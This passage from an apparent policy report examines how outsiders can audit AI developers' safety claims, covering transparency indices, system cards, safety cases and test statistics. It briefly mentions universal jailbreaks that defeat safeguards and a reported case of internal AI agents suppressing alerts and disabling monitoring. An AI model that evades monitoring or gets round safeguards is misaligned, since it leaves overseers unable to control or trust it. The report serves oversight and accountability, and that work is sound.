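Social media companies have a similar history of voluntary disclosure. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, describe how Google began in 2010 to publish how many government requests it received to remove content or hand over information. Only 6 companies published such transparency reports in 2012. The practice spread quickly after Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance in 2013, and 88 technology companies had published one by 2021. The companies chose what to measure and how, and they rarely gave outsiders enough access to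 validate the figures. Since 2021, new voluntary reporting by the major platforms has declined steeply, and X has stopped updating its transparency page.

The EU's Digital Services Act required X to state, in its first compulsory report, how many of its content moderators worked in each language. X reported more than 2,000 whose primary language was English, and at most two for each of several others, including Dutch, Italian and Polish. These are the company's own figures, but they are specific enough for an auditor to compare with payroll records, and X had little apparent reason to volunteer them.

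### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most systematic record of what AI developers disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. "Foundation model" is their term for the large, general-purpose models that frontier developers train. The researchers ask 100 yes-or-no questions about each company and give it a point each time it has disclosed enough for a yes. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives the results of all three editions.

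| Edition | Companies scored | Who compiled the information | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | The researchers | The original 100 | 37 |
| 2024 | 14 | The companies | The same 100 | 58 |
| 2025 | 13 | 7 companies; the researchers for the other 6 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new | 40.7 |

The 2025 edition was still the latest when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) covered it in mid-October 2026.

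Both the rise and the fall in the average look larger than they are. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to write their own reports, and the companies disclosed new information in them, worth about 17 points each on average. In 2025 fewer companies did this, and the researchers made some questions stricter. For example, a company could previously get a point for saying its language model was capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

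The mix of companies also changed. Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, and seven of them scored lower. Meta fell from 60 to 31, Mistral from 55 to 18 and OpenAI from 49 to 35, while IBM rose from 64 to 95. Even these scores are not fully comparable, because the questions changed, and Anthropic and Mistral, which wrote their own reports in 2024, left the researchers to compile them in 2025. The best evidence of a real decline is therefore information that companies once disclosed and then stopped disclosing. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training dataset, but neither company disclosed this information in 2025. Wan and colleagues give other examples of companies disclosing less about a subject than they had before, and some of these bear on safety, such as how OpenAI enforces its usage policies.

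Much of the index covers matters that a safety auditor might not ask about, such as water use or how a company pays the people who label its data, but the answers on risk are more relevant. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their flagship models could do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested the models for risks before release and reported the results at release. Eight listed the safeguards they had trained into the model, but only three published evidence of how well those safeguards worked. Only IBM released the code and prompts that would let an outsider repeat its risk tests.

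Developers often say which risks they considered and which safeguards they used, but much less often give a result that could turn out to be wrong. Wan and colleagues argue that developers disclose more about capabilities than about risks because disclosing capabilities benefits them. A good score on a mathematics test helps to sell a model, whereas a published risk could help a customer to sue.

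The index also suggests that unravelling needs customers who care about disclosure. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored more than twice as high on average as those that sell to both businesses and consumers. A business that builds on a model takes on some of its risks, so it has a reason to ask about them that a consumer choosing a chatbot mostly lacks. However, the sample includes only four companies that sell mainly to businesses, and one of them, Amazon, is an exception with a score of 39.

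Investors don't seem to punish silence much either. OpenAI lost 14 points in a year when, as Wan and colleagues note, it was the most valuable private company in the world. This is weak evidence on its own, since investors had plenty of other reasons to like OpenAI, but the company would have been unlikely to disclose less if investors treated silence as the worst possible news. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, rather than on incentives across the industry.

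The companies that refused to take part illustrate Dye's problem, because the reasons they gave may be true, but a company with something to hide could give the same ones. Wan and colleagues approached 23 developers and scored 13. One that declined said it didn't consider itself an AI developer, another said this kind of transparency didn't suit companies selling to businesses, and a third said its team was too busy.

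### Late and missing system cards

Auditors would naturally start with system cards, but in 2025 several came out late or not at all. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March and published its model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a card in August. OpenAI didn't publish one for GPT-4.1, which it released in April, and told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

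Google and OpenAI both had an explanation, and GPT-4.1 was less capable than some of OpenAI's other models. But each explanation depended on the company's own view of what counts as a full release or a frontier model. Meanwhile, people were using the models, and an auditor who wanted to check the companies' safety claims about them had very little information to use.

A developer can also publish a document on time but leave out much of what earlier ones contained. Wan and colleagues compare how OpenAI's system cards describe the enforcement of its usage policies. The card for GPT-4 described human reviewers, automated systems for spotting violations, and warnings, suspensions and bans for repeat offenders. An auditor could ask for the records of those suspensions. The card for o3, a 2025 model, was much sparser, and the passage they quote mentions only the model's ability to refuse to use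 its image generator if a request may break the rules. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 that set out categories of harmful behaviour, but it published no technical report for Llama 4.

### Commitments to the White House

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, including commitments to test models for dangerous capabilities, protect them from theft, and report publicly on their limitations. Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the commitments into 30 smaller ones and searched what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that they had kept each one.

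On average, the 16 companies showed evidence of keeping 53% of the smaller commitments. OpenAI had the highest score, at 83%, and Apple the lowest, at 13%. All 16 reported what their models could do, but 11 showed no evidence of keeping any part of the commitment to protect model weights.

A company with a low score may still have kept its commitments. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, so a company could have excellent security without ever having promised to describe it. High scores are just as unreliable, since fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because they didn't make models that produced either.

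The wording caused much of the trouble. Companies had committed "generally" to goals such as protecting children and empowering their trust and safety teams. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point on children for working with two child-protection organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child abuse material. Two researchers with access to the same documents scored every item separately and disagreed on about a quarter. Auditors with full access to the companies would have had the same difficulty, because they couldn't determine from internal records what a company meant by "empowering" a team.

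The White House also did not set up a way to monitor whether companies kept their promises. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has met them, and that companies report on their progress, for example after six months.

Asking a specific question can get developers to disclose more, even without a law. For the 2025 index, Wan and colleagues asked 13 developers about protecting model weights. Eight disclosed enough for a point, and some of them did so for the first time because of the index. The two studies cover different companies and use different tests, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, some developers probably said nothing earlier because nobody had asked them for anything precise.

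### Anthropic's pause pledge

In its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development of more capable models if it didn't have adequate safeguards for them. This was one of the industry's firmest promises. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped it. Anthropic no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

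Anthropic's stated reason was that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. This argument is serious because a company that makes a demanding promise bears the whole burden if its competitors promise nothing, and customers may not notice the difference. It is also a reason to think that a pause rule would have to bind every developer, since a single company can't hold to one for long without falling behind.

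The change made Anthropic's policy harder to audit in one respect. An auditor could have tested the old pledge by checking whether work stopped during any gap between a model reaching a threshold and the safeguards being ready. Under the new version, she would also have to decide whether Anthropic had a significant lead, which depends partly on competitors' unreleased models that neither she nor Anthropic can see.

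In other respects, version 3.0 gives auditors more to work with. It commits Anthropic to publishing regular risk reports and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of its plans. Auditors can extract claims from such documents, as METR did with the earlier report on sabotage. But the new policy also shows that a developer can rewrite a voluntary promise when keeping it would become burdensome, so customers and auditors can't count on the promise lasting.

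### Developers' reasons for withholding

Developers have legitimate reasons for saying less than an auditor would like. Google gave Wan and colleagues some of the most detailed reasons. It worries that describing its training data would help someone "poison" the data by planting material that corrupts the model. It also argues that figures for computing power, combined with details of a model's design, could reveal trade secrets to competitors and help attackers reverse-engineer the system. These reasons are specific to the question, so readers can dispute them. Anthropic instead answered 27 of the 100 questions with a standard sentence about protecting its competitive advantage and intellectual property.

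Misuse is a particular concern when developers publish the details behind safety claims. A full account of a biological weapons test would include the questions and the model's best answers, which nobody should publish. An attacker could use a precise description of a filter to work out how to get around it. Brundage and colleagues agree that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential, and that outsiders would often need expert help to interpret them.

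But these are mostly reasons to keep the evidence from the public rather than from an auditor. Companies already show sensitive information to their financial auditors, to potential buyers and to the security firms they hire to break into their systems, all under controlled terms. A checkable claim can also reveal much less than the evidence behind it. A developer could publish the name of a test, the version of the model it tested, the date, the threshold and whether the model stayed below it, without publishing the questions. In a few cases even that might reveal too much, for example if the name of the test gave away a weakness. The developer could then make the claim privately to a regulator.

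Anthropic and Google both cited security or competition as reasons for withholding other information, yet both described their protections against the theft of model weights in enough detail to earn the index's point for weight security. Wan and colleagues believe that developers can disclose at this level with little or no loss of security.

Disclosure also takes money and staff time. According to Bommasani and colleagues, social media companies had to build substantial internal systems to measure what they reported and maintain them across many countries. Some critics wondered whether the money would have done more good spent on reducing harm. Developers could fairly ask the same about safety reports, especially if each government wants a different one. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that a common format could lower the cost. Cost alone doesn't explain who discloses, though. Writer and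 AI21 Labs, two start-ups with far fewer resources than Google or Meta, had the second and third highest scores in the 2025 index.

Developers are less likely to mention legal liability as a reason for withholding information. Confidentiality offers only limited protection from it, because a court can order a company to hand over unpublished documents. A developer that tests for a danger and records finding it has created evidence that a plaintiff could use later. Not testing avoids creating that evidence, though a court might still find the developer negligent for not testing. A rule that only required developers to report results would strengthen the temptation not to test, which is another reason for the rule to specify which tests they must run.

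## What makes a safety claim checkable

A developer could satisfy a loosely written disclosure rule on biological weapons with one sentence: "The model has robust safeguards against biological misuse." An auditor could spend a month inside the company and still be unable to show that this is false. Even if she got past the safeguards in an afternoon, the company could reply that "robust" never meant unbreakable, that she tested the wrong version, or that the output she got doesn't count as misuse.

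The sentence is invented, but it resembles many in published system cards. To make it checkable, the developer has to add enough detail that evidence could prove it wrong.

### Rewriting a vague claim

The developer should start by naming the version of the model, such as "version 2.1, released on 1 September 2026". The auditor would then ask for the release records and for a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code that changes if any number in the file changes. If the tested version and the version on the company's servers have the same hash, they are the same model. Customers can't compare the hashes themselves, but *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes preliminary research that might let them check using zero-knowledge proofs, with which a company can prove a fact about its data without revealing the data.

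Outside testers already write some statements this precisely. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reported that it tested two pre-release checkpoints (saved copies) of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 between 2 and 9 April 2026, with biological content filtering switched off. Readers can tell that the results show what the model can do without that filter, rather than what the public could get from the finished product.

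The developer also has to name its safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, filters on requests and replies, identity checks and account bans. The auditor would ask which of them are on everywhere people can reach the model, including for customers with special permissions. But a claim that names exact filters can quickly go out of date. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that retrains its filters every 24 hours to close newly discovered gaps. Such a developer could instead promise a minimum standard, such as replacing a filter only with one that does at least as well on the same test.

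To be checkable, a claim like "robust against biological misuse" has to be put in measurable terms. Clymer and colleagues define the misuser as a novice with little or no relevant experience and a budget of less than $30,000. They grade each reply from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards). A developer could use this scale and count any reply of 0.2 or more as a failure. "Robust" could mean that the model rarely helps people who simply ask, or that people who try to trick it need a long time to succeed, so the developer should make a separate claim about each. The auditor would ask for the grading instructions and regrade a sample of replies.

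An auditor would also need to know what kind of requests the test contained. In an August update to its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI's main measure is "not_unsafe", which records whether the model avoided output that OpenAI's policy forbids. The company says it deliberately chose difficult conversations, so the error rates don't represent average use. The auditor would therefore need the policy to know what counted as an error, and she couldn't assume that a 5% error rate meant one in every twenty replies users receive is bad.

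The developer also has to say, before running the test, what result would count as failure. Otherwise it could find that the model gave dangerous help 3% of the time and decide afterwards that 3% counts as robust. The auditor would look for a dated document that set the threshold before the test, ideally one the company had filed with an outsider.

The developer should also describe the test and how hard the testers tried, since testers who give up after an hour will find almost any model safe. The auditor would ask for the requests, transcripts and timesheets. She would also ask for the testers' qualifications and terms of pay, since people who earn a bonus for getting past a filter have more reason to persist. She would ask for the test dates because attackers keep inventing new methods. She would also ask for every run, including any that the company discarded, because the margin of error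 depends on the actual number of trials.

Finally, the claim needs an expiry condition. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to carry explicit assumptions and to lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds, and a developer can write its own claims in the same way. The auditor would ask for a log of changes to the model and a list of the weaknesses that people had reported since the test. With all these additions, the original sentence might become:

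> Between 3 and 28 August 2026, we tested version 2.1 (released on 1 September) with the same refusal training and filters as the public app. Outside biologists wrote 600 requests representing the help a novice would need to produce a known pathogen. The model gave no useful answers (0.2 or more on our published scale), so with 95% confidence its failure rate on requests like these is below 0.5%. Ten paid outside testers then spent 40 hours each trying to get round the safeguards, and none obtained useful answers to more than 5% of the requests. We would have judged the safeguards inadequate if the upper limit on the failure rate had exceeded 1%, or if any tester had obtained useful answers to more than 10% of the requests. We filed both thresholds with a government institute on 20 July. This claim lapses if we weaken a filter, give the model new laboratory tools, or learn of a method that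 obtains useful answers to more than 10% of the requests.

The auditor now has several ways to discover that the claim is false. The hashes might not match, a reply might score 0.4 when she regrades it, or a timesheet might show that a tester spent six hours rather than 40.

Some specific claims still cannot be checked. A developer could state that it removed from its training data every paper on making viruses more dangerous. That claim is precise, but an outsider who can only question the finished model cannot reliably confirm it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) recommends that governments not require data disclosures that nobody can verify unless they also set up the means to verify them. A checkable claim therefore depends on the auditor's access as well as the developer's wording.

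A true claim can also prove less than readers think. Stanford HAI suggests asking what the developer is claiming, what it tested, and what evidence connects the two. In the rewritten claim, the connection depends on whether the 600 requests represent what a novice would need. An auditor can't settle that by counting, but she can have other biologists review the requests.

### What a clean test proves

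A model that fails none of 600 requests may still have a failure rate above zero, because the testers may have been lucky. Suppose that the true failure rate is p and that each of n requests is an independent draw from the same pool. The chance that all of them come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any failure rate so high that a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance. The highest rate they can't rule out is the solution to this equation:

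(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After 50 trials with no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. A developer needs about 300 failure-free trials to claim "fewer than 1%" and about 3,000 to claim "fewer than 0.1%". If one trial fails, the upper limit rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of trials, so claiming "fewer than 1%" would take about 475 trials.

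The trials also have to be independent. If a developer makes 300 requests by rewording 30 questions ten times each, the model's answers to the ten versions of a question will tend to succeed or fail together. In the worst case the test amounts to only 30 trials, which leaves an upper limit of about 10%. An auditor can often spot this by reading the requests.

Attackers violate the formula's assumptions more seriously. The formula covers requests drawn from the same pool as the test, but an attacker looks for requests outside that pool and changes approach each time the model refuses. Even an attacker who picked requests at random could keep trying. If the failure rate is 1%, someone who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. The developer used the same arithmetic to claim a failure rate of at most 1% after 300 clean trials.

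Attackers can also share what they find. A "universal jailbreak" is a method that gets a model to answer almost any request it would otherwise refuse, as if it had no safeguards. Once somebody posts one online, the safeguards' failure rate for everyone who uses it could go from under 1% to nearly 100% overnight. Clymer and colleagues note that safeguards can become less effective after release as more people attack them.

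A developer can measure its safeguards by how many hours attackers need to get around them, rather than by a failure rate. It pays a "red team" to attack its own model. Each member tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer plots the number of answers obtained against the time spent. Banning the testers' accounts would keep interrupting the test, so the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds the time a real attacker would have lost getting a new account. A separate team works out how long that takes.

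To turn hours into an estimate of risk, the developer also needs to know how long attackers would keep trying. Clymer and colleagues rely partly on expert surveys for such inputs, and an auditor can check a timesheet much more easily than an expert's guess.

The number of testers matters too. If all ten testers in the rewritten claim stay below the 10% limit, the same arithmetic shows only that fewer than about 26% of equally skilled people would exceed it in 40 hours. (This uses the exact formula because 3/n is too rough for small numbers.) That isn't very reassuring for a model with millions of users. The developer could hire more testers or give them longer, but it should at least describe the result as a finding about ten people.

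### How many published claims outsiders can check

Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, examines whether an outsider could validate developers' claims using only what was released alongside them. It covers 61 claims in 16 public documents from 12 developers. Only 21% of the claims, or about 13, were directly verifiable under Chaudhury's own six-field reproducibility rubric. The most common problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and lack of access to the information or systems needed to assess the test.

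An auditor working inside a company could probably verify more than 21%. She could ask for the missing procedure and get access to the test. Ambiguous wording is harder to fix, as it was with the White House commitments. If the company explains now what it meant by a word like "robust", the auditor is checking a new claim.

Chaudhury presents the study as a proof of concept. It has one author, and another researcher might have chosen a different rubric or scored some claims differently. The sample is also only 61 claims, so even if they were a random selection, the true share could be anywhere from about 13% to 33%.

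Another single-author ICML study had a larger sample. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated 412 claims in 68 model cards from Hugging Face (a site where developers share models) and 24 reports from HELM (a Stanford project that compares models). Overall, 38.1% of the claims were well supported. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. The two studies' percentages aren't comparable because they used different measures and Hugging Face hosts models from many non-frontier developers. Both studies still found that readers had to take most of the claims at least partly on trust.

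### The STREAM standard

Developers could avoid many of these problems by following a checklist. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose one for reporting tests of whether a model has dangerous chemical or biological abilities. They wrote it with feedback from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

- how the test relates to a specific threat
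- how the testers built and graded it
- which version of the model they used, with which safeguards, and how they tried to bring out its full abilities
- the results, with a margin of error and the number of runs
- how human experts, or some other point of comparison, performed
- what the developer concluded.

A report gets one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for partly satisfying it, and nothing otherwise. For example, it gets half a point if the developer states which safeguards were on during the test and whether the testers tried to get around them. For the full point, the developer must also state how hard the testers tried, for instance in hours, or why they didn't try.

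One criterion is whether the developer states what evidence would have changed its conclusion. In McCaslin and colleagues' sample answer, an imaginary developer would have raised its model's risk level if at least three of five conditions had been met. These include the model beating the average human expert on two or more tests, and the red team getting past the safeguards at least 40% of the time. The developer told two government institutes about the conditions before testing began, so it couldn't quietly change them when the results came in.

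The standard also lets a developer leave out a sensitive detail without losing points if it shares the detail with an independent party and that party provides a statement about it for the report. But the developer gets no credit for information that appears only in another document, because readers should be able to find all the evidence in one place.

STREAM covers only the quality of reporting. A badly designed test can get full marks if the developer describes it well enough for readers to see what is wrong with it. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe. The first version covers only tests with a fixed set of questions or tasks, and leaves out red-teaming and experiments on how much a model helps human novices.

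*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the standard's 28 criteria are alternatives to each other, so at most 23 can apply at once. Of those 23, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one report, but no single report came close to meeting 16 for any one test.

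| Report | Criteria at least partly met, for its best-reported test |
|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

None of the three met the remaining seven criteria. For example, none gave a sample question, full details of how the testers had brought out the model's abilities, or a concrete statement of what would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, but didn't explain how the combined results would determine the risk level. Without knowing that rule, an auditor can confirm every score in a report and still not know whether the developer broke it.

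Reed and colleagues also show why the form of a test matters. OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models on a harder version that requires every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier version had probably hidden a real improvement in a dangerous ability. An auditor who only confirmed the 59% would have found OpenAI's figure accurate and missed the difference between the models.

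A missing comparison can also make a safety claim harder to check. Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that 2.5 Pro had beaten the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others, although the human scores for the virology test came from the harder version.

The three reports predate STREAM, and the models they cover are now several generations old. Reed and colleagues chose them because they were among the most detailed available, so other developers' reports at the time were probably worse. All three authors also helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could score some criteria differently. They sent their scores to the companies for comment before finalising them. They had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

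### Safety cases

A developer that wants to claim its model is acceptably safe overall has to explain how its many test results and precautions together support that conclusion. Engineers call such an explanation a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), safety cases formally began in the British nuclear industry in 1965 and later spread to other industries, including cars and healthcare. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included them in their safety frameworks.

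The paper by Clymer and colleagues on misuse safeguards is a worked example for an imaginary AI assistant. Its main claim is that the assistant doesn't raise the risk of some large-scale harm above a threshold, T. That depends on three supporting claims:

- The assistant could raise the risk only by helping novices along one particular route.
- If the safeguards stay on and the developer follows its procedures, the risk from that route will stay below T.
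- The safeguards will stay on and keep working.

Each of these claims needs its own support. To show that the risk will stay below the threshold T, for instance, the developer argues that it can cautiously predict the risk a month ahead and can fix any growing problem within a month. The prediction depends on more specific claims, namely that the test requests represent what real misusers would ask, that the red team is more capable than the average novice, and that the model behaves in tests as it does in use.

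An auditor can check the most specific claims against evidence and question the reasoning that connects them. If she finds another way the assistant could help a novice, the main claim no longer follows, even if every test result is accurate. This is harder with a system card that lists results without explaining how much the conclusion depends on each.

The case also covers changes after release. The developer keeps testing, monitors social media and black markets for new ways around its safeguards, and commits to tightening them or restricting access before the estimated risk reaches T. An auditor who returned six months later could check whether it had done so. However, the example leaves T blank, and a real developer would have to quantify a risk that its safety framework may describe only in words.

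Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the practice behind it. Engineers argue that an aircraft is safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. In safety cases for AI, the argument is mostly that a finished model is safe to release because its developer looked for dangerous behaviour and didn't find any. That is a weaker argument, especially if the developer didn't search thoroughly. One published example cites test results as direct evidence that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without explaining why the results support that claim.

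A safety case can also become a bureaucratic exercise that approves whatever the company was going to do anyway, which safety engineers call "paper safety". Anyone arguing that a model is safe will be tempted to look for evidence that it is. Some AI researchers have suggested reviewing each safety case alongside a "risk case" arguing that the model is unsafe, but Feakins and colleagues point out that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. An auditor can provide some of the opposing argument by looking for evidence against the safety case as well as checking the evidence in it.

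### Hiding a false claim among true ones

A full safety case or a long system card may contain dozens of claims, and an auditor may have time to check only a few, so adding true claims can make a false one harder to find. Suppose a document contains ten claims, one of them false, and the auditor checks five at random. She has a 50% chance of finding the false one. If the developer adds 30 true claims and she still checks five, her chance falls to 12.5%.

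Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, work out how much a reader should trust a document after it passes such a check. For a document with n claims, of which f are false, an auditor who checks b of them at random will miss every false one with this probability:

q = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

Here C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b claims from n. Suppose the reader initially thinks the document is equally likely to be entirely true or to contain false claims. After a clean check, the probability that it is entirely true is 1 / (1 + q). With one false claim to find and five checks, this probability is 67% for a document of ten claims and 53% for one of 40. The longer document is more likely to pass, but passing should raise the reader's confidence in it only slightly.

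An auditor can compensate by checking more claims, but the work grows quickly with the length of the document. If an unreliable document contains two false claims, and the reader wants to be at least 80% sure that a document is reliable after the auditor finds no false claims, the auditor has to check five claims in a document of ten, or 40 in a document of 80.

Bańka and Chudziak studied AI-generated documents, such as summaries in digital libraries, rather than system cards. For their experiments, they assembled sets of claims from two public collections of factual statements that other researchers had already labelled as supported or not. Their simulated auditor picked claims at random and never made a mistake. The results matched the formula closely, as they had to under those conditions, so the experiments confirm the arithmetic but don't show how well real audits work. Bańka and Chudziak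 also acknowledge that real documents may contain claims of unequal importance, or errors that tend to occur together.

Because some claims matter more than others, an auditor can deal with padding by checking the important ones. Suppose a developer makes 40 claims, but the conclusion that its model is safe depends on only five, and the rest cover matters like staff training days. The auditor can catch any falsehood among those five by checking them, so the developer gains nothing by adding 30 more claims about training days.

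Someone has to rank the claims by how much the conclusion depends on them. STREAM asks developers to explain how much each test contributed to their conclusion, and in their model answer McCaslin and colleagues label the evidence as primary, important, supporting or minor. The structure of a safety case also provides a ranking, because the auditor can remove a claim and see whether the conclusion still follows. But a developer might label an awkward claim as minor so that the auditor won't check it. The auditor should therefore be free to change the ranking, and should still check a few low-ranked claims at random.

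Ranking claims by importance helps an auditor only if she has time to check all the important ones. A disclosure rule that requires precise statements on a few well-chosen subjects may therefore help an audit more than one that only makes developers write more.

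## The areas in which developers have to make claims

A disclosure rule could start from the four kinds of risk that Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover: deliberate misuse, models behaving in ways nobody intended, theft of models or data, and "emergent social phenomena", such as users becoming addicted to a chatbot. They compared these with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of reported harms. The four categories covered every incident except those that did not involve a frontier system, such as incidents with self-driving cars, or did not cause very significant harm. Brundage and colleagues chose to leave out slower changes to society, such as people losing skills because AI does their analysis for them.

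A developer can create these risks through its product, but also through a model that only its own staff use, a badly isolated test or a rushed decision to release. So it has to make claims about what it does internally as well as the product.

### Claims about the product

For misuse, a developer has to state both what the model can do without its safeguards and how well the safeguards work. A harmless model and a dangerous one behind good filters could both refuse every request in a test, but only the dangerous one becomes a serious problem if the filters fail. Suppose a developer claims that version 2.1, with its safeguards off, completed none of 40 simulated attacks on company networks in 20 attempts at each. The auditor would ask for the log of every run on the test servers, which should contain 800 attempts. If it contains 1,100, the developer may have left some out of its claim.

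Unintended behaviour is harder to describe in advance, but developers can still count it. A developer might claim that its coding agents (programs that use a model to carry out a task in many steps) deleted files without permission in at most 5 of the 2 million tasks they did for employees in August. The auditor would look for deletions in the agents' action logs and check employees' requests to restore lost files, in case the logs had missed any.

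A promise to add safeguards in certain circumstances is checkable only if it is clear when those circumstances apply. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. Fortune (2026) reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex apparently without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misinterpreted the framework, but also called the framework's wording "ambiguous". An auditor could have found out which safeguards were running on the day of release, but would have had much more trouble deciding whether the framework required others.

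Emotional dependence develops over weeks of conversation, so a test of single replies will mostly miss it. A developer could instead state what share of its users talk to the chatbot for more than four hours a day, and the auditor could confirm the figure from usage records. Long use isn't always dependence, so the auditor would also want to know about the content of the conversations. The developer might claim that its chatbot gave details of a crisis line in at least 95% of the September conversations in which a user showed signs of suicidal intent. To check this, outside clinicians would have to read a random sample of conversations, including some that the company's filter hadn't flagged, because the company could otherwise reach 95% by recognising only the most obvious cases.

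Courts may soon have to judge much vaguer assurances. The Florida Attorney General alleges in a civil complaint that OpenAI falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe, and that the product causes behavioural addiction. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm from its chatbot by mid-November 2026. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT. A judge deciding whether "safe" was false will face much the same difficulty as an auditor, unless OpenAI defined the word at the time.

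### Claims about the company

A company can defend its public product well and still leave the model's weights exposed on a training server. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the product's filters, so claims about the filters would no longer matter. At least two frontier developers have had AI research stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues. A developer might claim that no more than 60 employees can copy the weights of version 2.1, and that two of them must approve each copy. The auditor would count the people with access, then search the record of outgoing transfers for unapproved copies.

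Outsiders may not know that a model exists while only the company's staff are using it. A developer could state that it began using version 3 internally on 4 May, and that agents running on it can't change their own monitoring. The auditor would check the date against records of computing power, which show what models ran on the company's chips and when. Brundage and colleagues add that gaps in these records could mean the company has lost track of its activities or is trying to mislead the auditor. A report that California's governor released in November 2026 proposes requiring developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. An auditor could check that figure against the same records.

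The claim about monitoring needs more care. According to the Associated Press, California's attorney general says OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. An auditor would therefore need at least one log that the agents couldn't alter.

Developers sometimes remove a model's safeguards during tests and training. The main protection is then that the model runs in an isolated environment. A developer could claim that models under test can connect only to a fixed list of addresses, and that staff get an alert within ten minutes if a model tries to connect to any other address. The auditor would check the alerts against network records kept outside the environment. The auditor could also attempt an unlisted connection and time the alert.

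Auditors also need claims about who decides on a release and on what evidence, because safety teams can be pressured to narrow their work or sign off early to meet a launch date. A developer could claim that its board's safety committee approved version 2.1 on 28 August after reading the full test results, and that no safety employee had an unresolved objection. The auditor would ask for the dated minutes, the release checklist and the log of staff concerns. She would also interview staff, since the log won't include objections that employees were talked out of raising.

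Sometimes outsiders can't tell whether the evidence exists. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for "loss of control", but had not published them for its recent releases. OpenAI might have skipped the assessments, or done them and kept them private. An auditor with access to the release records could find out which.

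### What company policies and laws cover

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues compared how fully company safety policies, state laws and the EU's code of practice covered their four kinds of risk. The policies came from developers such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the laws were California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Information security was the only risk that all three covered fully. The EU code also fully covered misuse and unintended behaviour, which the company policies and state laws covered only partially. Social harms had the weakest coverage. The company policies and the EU code covered them partially, and the state laws left them out.

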